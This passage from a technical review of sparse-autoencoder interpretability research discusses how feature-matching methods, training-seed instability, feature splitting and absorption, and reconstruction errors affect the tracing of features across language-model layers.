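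Precision and recall both depend on which triples were tested. The filtering keeps only features that are active together, so it removes pairs like the surname features for English and French. Without activation data, cosine similarity would also match those pairs, and its precision would be lower. The filtering also discards weakly active features, so recall is measured against the strong triples that remained, not against all causal links between the layers.

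A fixed cut-off makes recall look especially poor. In Gemma, Droste and colleagues also ranked triples by cosine and took the top 30,000. The ranking by update and target included 68.2% of the strong triples they had found, while the ranking by state and target included only 13.8%. Ranking recovered far more than a cut-off of 0.7 did. But they had looked for strong triples only among the candidates with the highest interaction scores, so 68.2% isn't the recall for all of Gemma's triples.

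Recall also depends on the claim being tested. In Li's experiment, no pair with a low cosine passed, because two features that add the same thing to the same layer must have similar decoder vectors. Between layers, a feature can cause another with a completely different decoder vector to activate. A low cosine is therefore much stronger evidence against two features being the same than against one affecting the other.

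The Pythia and Gemma results cover only one pair of layers in each model, and Droste and colleagues call them preliminary. They leave open how much the low recall depends on the model's size, the layers, the type of SAE and how they pruned the triples.

### Methods compared on the same features

Cao and colleagues compared several ways to match features, including a causal baseline. For each target feature, this baseline uses attribution patching to choose the earlier feature that most affects it. The table shows the share of matches that their language-model judge rated as similar.

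| Model and SAE site | Layers | Decoder cosine | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, residual stream | 5 to 6 | 66.2% | 8.6% |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 5 to 11 | 20.0% | 10.6% |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 0 to 11 | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 12 to 13 | 20.4% | 27.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 12 to 25 | 10.0% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 0 to 25 | 8.4% | 11.6% |

Attribution is very poor at finding features with similar meanings in neighbouring layers of GPT-2's residual stream, where features often persist and cosine similarity can find their copies. The attributions may still be correct, since a feature can contribute a lot to another without sharing its meaning. On Gemma's MLP outputs, which don't carry features forward in the same way, attribution does slightly better than cosine similarity, but neither finds many matches.

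Cao and colleagues also used each method to group the features in a circuit. A language model described half of a group's features, then tried to pick out the other half from a set that included features from other groups. For circuits of 200 features, attribution's groups gave the lowest accuracy of the four methods, at 52.7% in Gemma and 65.4% in GPT-2. Accuracy was 55.2% and 71.8% with decoder cosine, and 64.0% and 73.7% with optimal transport. Both tests favor methods that match features with similar meanings, so they can't measure which method is best at finding causes.

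A comparison by weights has the opposite limitation. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train each layer's features to predict the next layer's active features. They compare their method with seven others, including ordinary SAEs, transcoders, crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders, on eight language models. One measure is the share of a feature's total absolute virtual weight that goes to its five strongest links.

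Kaneko and colleagues report stronger links between neighbouring layers than the other methods produce. However, a feature can have all its virtual weight on one later feature and never affect that feature, as in the example with English and French surnames. Kaneko and colleagues themselves describe these weights as potential coupling, because the weights leave out the biases and which features are active on a given input. Their training method also directly encourages one layer to predict the next, so they treat interventions and ablations as the main independent evidence.

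### Do most features persist or not?

The choice of evidence also helps explain why findings about how long features last seem to conflict. Laptev and colleagues cite the SAE Match results as evidence that most residual-stream features change relatively little from layer to layer. Balcells and colleagues found that more than half of GPT-2's features appear or disappear at each layer, and up to 80% in later layers.

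These studies used different models and SAEs, and they also measured different things. SAE Match pairs every feature with another and measures how close the two are. Balcells and colleagues count a feature as persistent only if its correlation with a feature at the next layer is at least 0.95. The surname features A and B fail this test despite a decoder cosine similarity of 0.9.

A correlation of 0.95 is a demanding standard. Suppose a later feature is active on a share $p$ of an earlier feature's tokens, with the same strength, and on no others. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the activation similarity between the two features is then $\sqrt p$. For rare features, the correlation is nearly the same, so the later feature must keep at least 90% of the earlier one's tokens for the correlation to reach 0.95. If a feature splits into two equal halves with the same decoder vector, each half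 has a cosine of 1 with the original but a correlation of about 0.71. Matching by cosine would therefore identify both halves with the original feature, while matching by correlation at 0.95 would count one feature as lost and two as new.

Activation correlation can also match features across layers when cosine similarity does not. Lindsey and colleagues found that crosscoder features often change direction from layer to layer. If such a feature stays active on the same tokens, its activations would still correlate across layers, but the cosine similarity between its directions could be low enough to make it look like a new feature.

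Results for GPT-2 suggest the criterion matters even within one model. When Cao and colleagues matched features between layers 5 and 6 by decoder cosine, the judge found similar meanings in 66.2% of cases. Many features can therefore have a recognisable counterpart at the next layer without a near-exact copy there. The two studies used different SAEs, though, so the criterion may not explain the whole gap.

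The studies also disagree about later layers. Laptev and colleagues found fewer new features after layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, whereas turnover in GPT-2 rose with depth. Both results could occur if features narrow, becoming active on fewer tokens from one layer to the next. Suppose an earlier feature is active on 10,000 tokens and its successor on 5,000 of them. The successor always has an active predecessor, which is what Laptev and colleagues check, but the correlation between the two features is only 0.71.

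But narrowing can't explain every feature that Balcells and colleagues count as disappearing. The ones they plotted had low necessity for every feature at the next layer, whereas a narrower successor would give high necessity. Applying both criteria to the same SAEs would show how much of the disagreement comes from the definition of persistence and how much from the models and dictionaries.

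## How flaws in the dictionaries affect the links

When a feature at one layer has no counterpart at the next, the model may have stopped representing it, or the next layer's SAE may have failed to learn it. Linking methods can't easily distinguish these cases, because they work with the dictionaries rather than directly with the model.

### Training the same layer twice

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much of a dictionary depends on chance. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The runs differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights. They matched the features one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a feature as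 shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

Only 42% of the features were shared between SAEs trained with different seeds. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, the figure was 30%. The share of features without a counterpart fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in one SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

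A feature without a counterpart can still be meaningful. One such feature responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict quite accurately which texts activate it. The one-to-one rule paired it with a feature for fragments inside longer words, though their cosine similarity was only 0.10.

A match rate between layers is hard to interpret without a baseline match rate between SAEs trained on the same layer from different seeds. Suppose 50% of the features at layer 11 have a match at layer 12. If two SAEs trained on layer 11 also match on only 50% of their features, the match rate between layers is no evidence that the model changed anything between them. If the two SAEs match on 95%, most of the features without a match at layer 12 probably reflect a real difference between the layers. The baseline must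 use the same matching rule, type of SAE and amount of training as the comparison between layers, because all of these affect the match rate.

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M from three seeds and found that sparsity matters a great deal. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares several types of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2. Both studies match each feature to its nearest neighbour by decoder vector, with a cut-off of 0.7.

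| Study | SAE | What counts as shared or stable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, TopK | Same partner by encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, TopK, $K=64$ | Match in both other seeds | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, TopK, $K=256$ | Match in both other seeds | 3% |
| *Unstable Features* | GPT-2, TopK, $K=64$ | Match in at least 95% of other seeds | 52% |
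| *Unstable Features* | GPT-2, JumpReLU, L0 of 58 | Match in at least 95% of other seeds | 62% |
| *Unstable Features* | GPT-2, ReLU, L0 of 62 | Match in at least 95% of other seeds | 81% |

The ReLU SAE was the most stable but explained less of the variance than the TopK SAE (83% versus 89%). Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries use ReLU and Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, so instability probably affects them less than it affects TopK collections such as Qwen-Scope.

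These results suggest that the correlation of 0.95 that Balcells and colleagues required between layers is very strict. Lim and colleagues compared the activations of each stable feature with those of its counterpart from another seed and found a median correlation of 0.90. With a cut-off of 0.95, at least half of these stable features would seem to disappear even between two SAEs trained on the same layer. ReLU SAEs may agree more closely than this, but some of the turnover that Balcells and colleagues found could come from the SAEs rather than from GPT-2.

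SAE Match may have the opposite problem. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, and they think the positive results of Balagansky and colleagues probably depend on this. Dictionaries that start from the same vectors may end up more alike than independent ones. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of another design, the archetypal SAE, to shared starting weights. However, Balagansky and colleagues found large differences between features with the same index in different layers, which should match if features had just stayed near a common starting point. Repeating SAE Match with a different seed for each layer would test whether the results depend on the shared seed. The same concern applies to the Gemma flow graphs of Laptev and colleagues.

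*Unstable Features* comes close to providing a seed baseline for links between layers in its GPT-2 experiments. It trained 21 SAEs per layer, sorted the features by how often they reappeared across those SAEs, and looked for a next-layer feature with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. Features that reappeared often were much more likely to have one. Some features that seem to vanish between layers therefore don't reappear reliably even in other SAEs trained on the same layer.

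Instability might contribute to SAE Match's failures in early layers, along with the uneven L0 values, but it can't explain most of them unless the Gemma Scope SAEs are much less stable than the TopK SAEs in this test. In GPT-2, the share of features that reappeared in at most 5% of other runs fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. In Gemma 2 2B, it was only 4% at layer 7 and 0.5% at layer 18.

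Instability across training seeds most harms methods that match features between separately trained dictionaries, whether they compare weights or activations. Attribution and ablation still measure what a particular feature contributes or causes, but dictionaries trained with another seed could produce a different graph of the same computation. Crosscoders avoid mismatches between layers, but their features could still change with a new seed.

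Feature descriptions don't reliably show whether a feature is stable. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, yet many features still got high interpretability scores. A language-model judge could therefore approve a link between two features that would not reappear if the dictionaries were retrained.

### Attempts to make dictionaries more consistent

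In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on the squared weights to the training loss. They tested it with TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using three seeds and the strict matching rule of Paulo and Belrose. Among features still in use after training, the fraction shared across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

However, the penalty also eliminated about 90% of the features, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 at $K=40$. By these figures, the number of shared features rose by a much smaller factor than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they didn't train an unpenalised SAE of that size to check.

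Their results also show why a seed baseline from one study can't be used in another. Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of their features had a decoder match above 0.7, while Lim and colleagues found 64% of features stable at the same layer of the same model. The dictionaries differed in size, and the amount of training may have differed too. Among the features Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable, the stable share was 15% after 50 million training tokens and 76% after 1 billion.

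*Position* is more optimistic. It reports a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations and argues that researchers should measure consistency routinely. But the score is an average over matched features, so it can be high even when many features match poorly. For example, it would be 0.80 if 70% of features had a similarity of 0.95 to their partners and the other 30% had 0.45.

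Another remedy is to combine several training runs. *Unstable Features* pooled the features from separately trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary had far fewer unstable features and explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But with ten seeds per layer, covering the residual stream of a 26-layer model would require training 260 SAEs.

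Lim and colleagues identify unreliable features with less computation by predicting each feature's stability from six statistics of a single SAE, such as how often the feature is active and how close its decoder vector is to its ten nearest neighbours. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the predictor ranks the stable one higher about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone. Contrary to their expectations, features with close neighbours were more stable than isolated ones. Someone tracing features could use these predictions to flag features that may be unreliable before looking for links, though the study tested only matches between seeds.

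Some unstable features may have no single correct match. *Unstable Features* reports that the unstable features of different SAEs span much the same subspaces, though their individual vectors differ. Suppose three perpendicular features in one SAE span a three-dimensional space. A feature from another SAE that lies in this space at equal angles to all three has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it has no match at a cut-off of 0.7. Comparing the subspaces that groups of features span would avoid this problem but would not link individual features.

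### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary can also divide a concept among its features in ways that make links hard to find. *Splitting* happens when one SAE has a single feature for a general concept and another, usually larger, SAE has several narrower ones. *Absorption* happens when a general feature stops activating in cases that a more specific feature covers, and the specific feature takes over the general one's contribution. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named absorption and studied both problems with features for the first letter of a word.

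Suppose a model carries the same "starts with S" signal unchanged from layer 11 to layer 12. The layer-11 dictionary has one feature for it, G, which is active on 1,000 tokens. The layer-12 dictionary could represent the signal in either of these ways:

| Layer-12 dictionary | Feature | Active tokens | Correlation with G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Starts with lowercase s | 600 | 0.77 |
| Split | Starts with capital S | 400 | 0.63 |
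| Absorbed | Starts with S, with some words missing | 850 | 0.92 |
| Absorbed | The word "short" | 50 | 0.22 |

One-to-one matching would give one half of the split feature an unrelated partner. With a correlation cut-off of 0.95, G seems to disappear in both cases and new features seem to replace it, although the model hasn't changed anything. This happens even in the absorbed dictionary, where the general feature still covers 85% of G's tokens. Necessity would reveal the connection, since G is active whenever any of the four later features is.

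Chanin and colleagues found a split in a layer-0 Gemma Scope dictionary, which has one feature for words starting with lowercase "l" and another for words starting with capital "L". They found absorption at layer 3, where feature 6510 responds to most words that start with S but not to "short". Feature 1085, which is a feature for "short", is active instead. Its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's similarity. But feature 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 is on other words, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the residual stream.

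Sparsity drives absorption. An SAE can represent "short" with two active features, one for the word and one for its first letter, but a single combined feature reconstructs the activation equally well. In a toy experiment with four known features, the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE learned a general feature that turned off whenever the specific one was active.

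Absorption is particularly harmful to attribution graphs and ablations on single prompts. At the word "short", the "starts with S" feature (6510) is off, so it would be missing from the graph and ablating it would do nothing. Someone could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues ablated feature 1085 instead, it had by far the largest effect of any feature on the model's ability to name the letter. The effect almost disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature. Matching features by their decoder vectors would also miss this role, because a similarity of 0.12 is too low to suggest a link.

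Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including the Gemma Scope residual-stream dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, with no obvious pattern across layers. If the dictionaries for neighbouring layers have different L0 values, absorption may affect one more than the other and produce a false change between layers. The test probably underestimates the problem because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely off and one other feature clearly dominates.

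Features can also seem to combine across layers when the model's representation has not changed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE might learn all nine combinations and represent it with one. If these were the dictionaries of neighbouring layers, the model would seem to combine colour and shape between them, even if it did nothing.

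Leask and colleagues deal with this by matching groups of features. They link every pair of features whose decoder similarity exceeds a cut-off and treat each connected set as a unit, so several features in one dictionary can correspond to several in another. When they swapped these groups between GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes, reconstruction improved on average, which suggests that the groups carried similar information. They used a cut-off of 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma Scope, so the right value depends on the dictionaries. All of these comparisons were within one layer. The method also doesn't establish which features within a group correspond to each other.

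Raising $K$ in a TopK SAE should reduce absorption, but Paulo and Belrose found that it also makes SAEs trained from different seeds agree less, and Lim and colleagues found the same.

### What the reconstruction error may contain

Links can also go missing because the dictionary leaves out part of the computation. The study that ablated the residual-stream errors in Gemma 2 2B's agreement circuit also investigated what those errors contain. It used prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which the model should continue with "go" rather than "goes".

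Faithfulness, the measure of performance, can take extreme values on prompts where the model is unsure of the verb, so they first kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model was confident. This correction lowered the average faithfulness of one circuit of about 1,000 nodes from 0.83 to 0.53.

They then replaced the residual-stream errors at the last word of the clause with their averages, in all but the final two layers. They restored the most important features in some later layers to their original values to see whether this would repair the damage.

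| Restored features | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| The "plural subject" feature at layer 18 | No improvement |
| The top 25 at layer 18 | About 0.6 |
| The top 25 at each of layers 18 and 19 | About 0.75 to 0.85 |
| The top 3 at each of layers 16 to 21 | Full recovery |

The errors mattered most in layers 14 to 17, just before the features that repaired the damage. Ablating the errors only from layer 18 onward had very little effect.

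The main hypothesis is that the errors contain unfinished features, which several layers build up together. Anthropic calls this cross-layer superposition. Suppose layers 15, 16 and 17 each add 2 units to a plural-subject direction, and each layer's SAE has a feature for that direction with a threshold of 5. The total is 2 after layer 15 and 4 after layer 16, so the feature is inactive and the signal remains in the error. After layer 17 the total is 6, and the feature activates. A flow graph could then attribute the feature to layer 17 alone, although that layer supplied only a third of the signal.

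The experiment is consistent with this hypothesis but doesn't confirm it, because restoring the later features restores the information about whether the subject is plural, whatever the errors contained. The errors might hold ordinary features that the SAEs failed to learn, although the researchers find it odd that about a dozen SAEs in a row would miss something as common as verb agreement. They also suggest that the errors could contain older, partly redundant mechanisms left over from training. Other parts of the model can compensate for an ablation, which makes the results harder to interpret.

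A crosscoder would allow a better test, because its features can span several layers. The researchers tried to train one, but many of its features never activated and its reconstruction wasn't as good as they wanted. They propose training one that includes layers 11 to 19 and finding its counterparts to the features that repaired the circuit. If the hypothesis is right, these counterparts should have larger decoder norms in the earlier layers where the errors matter more, and restoring only them should repair the circuit more efficiently. So far, the evidence for unfinished features in the errors comes from ablations on one grammatical task.

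Reconstruction errors, whatever they contain, are most misleading for methods that use only features, such as SAE Match, flow graphs and virtual weights between transcoder features. If part of a link passes through the error, these methods omit that part without indicating that it is missing. Sparse feature circuits and attribution graphs include error nodes that make the gap visible.

Larger dictionaries recover some of this missing information. Leask and colleagues took features from a larger SAE that had no close match in a smaller one and added them to the smaller SAE. This usually improved reconstruction, so part of the smaller SAE's error came from features it lacked. But larger dictionaries also have more absorption, and in Paulo and Belrose's experiments their features were less consistent across seeds.
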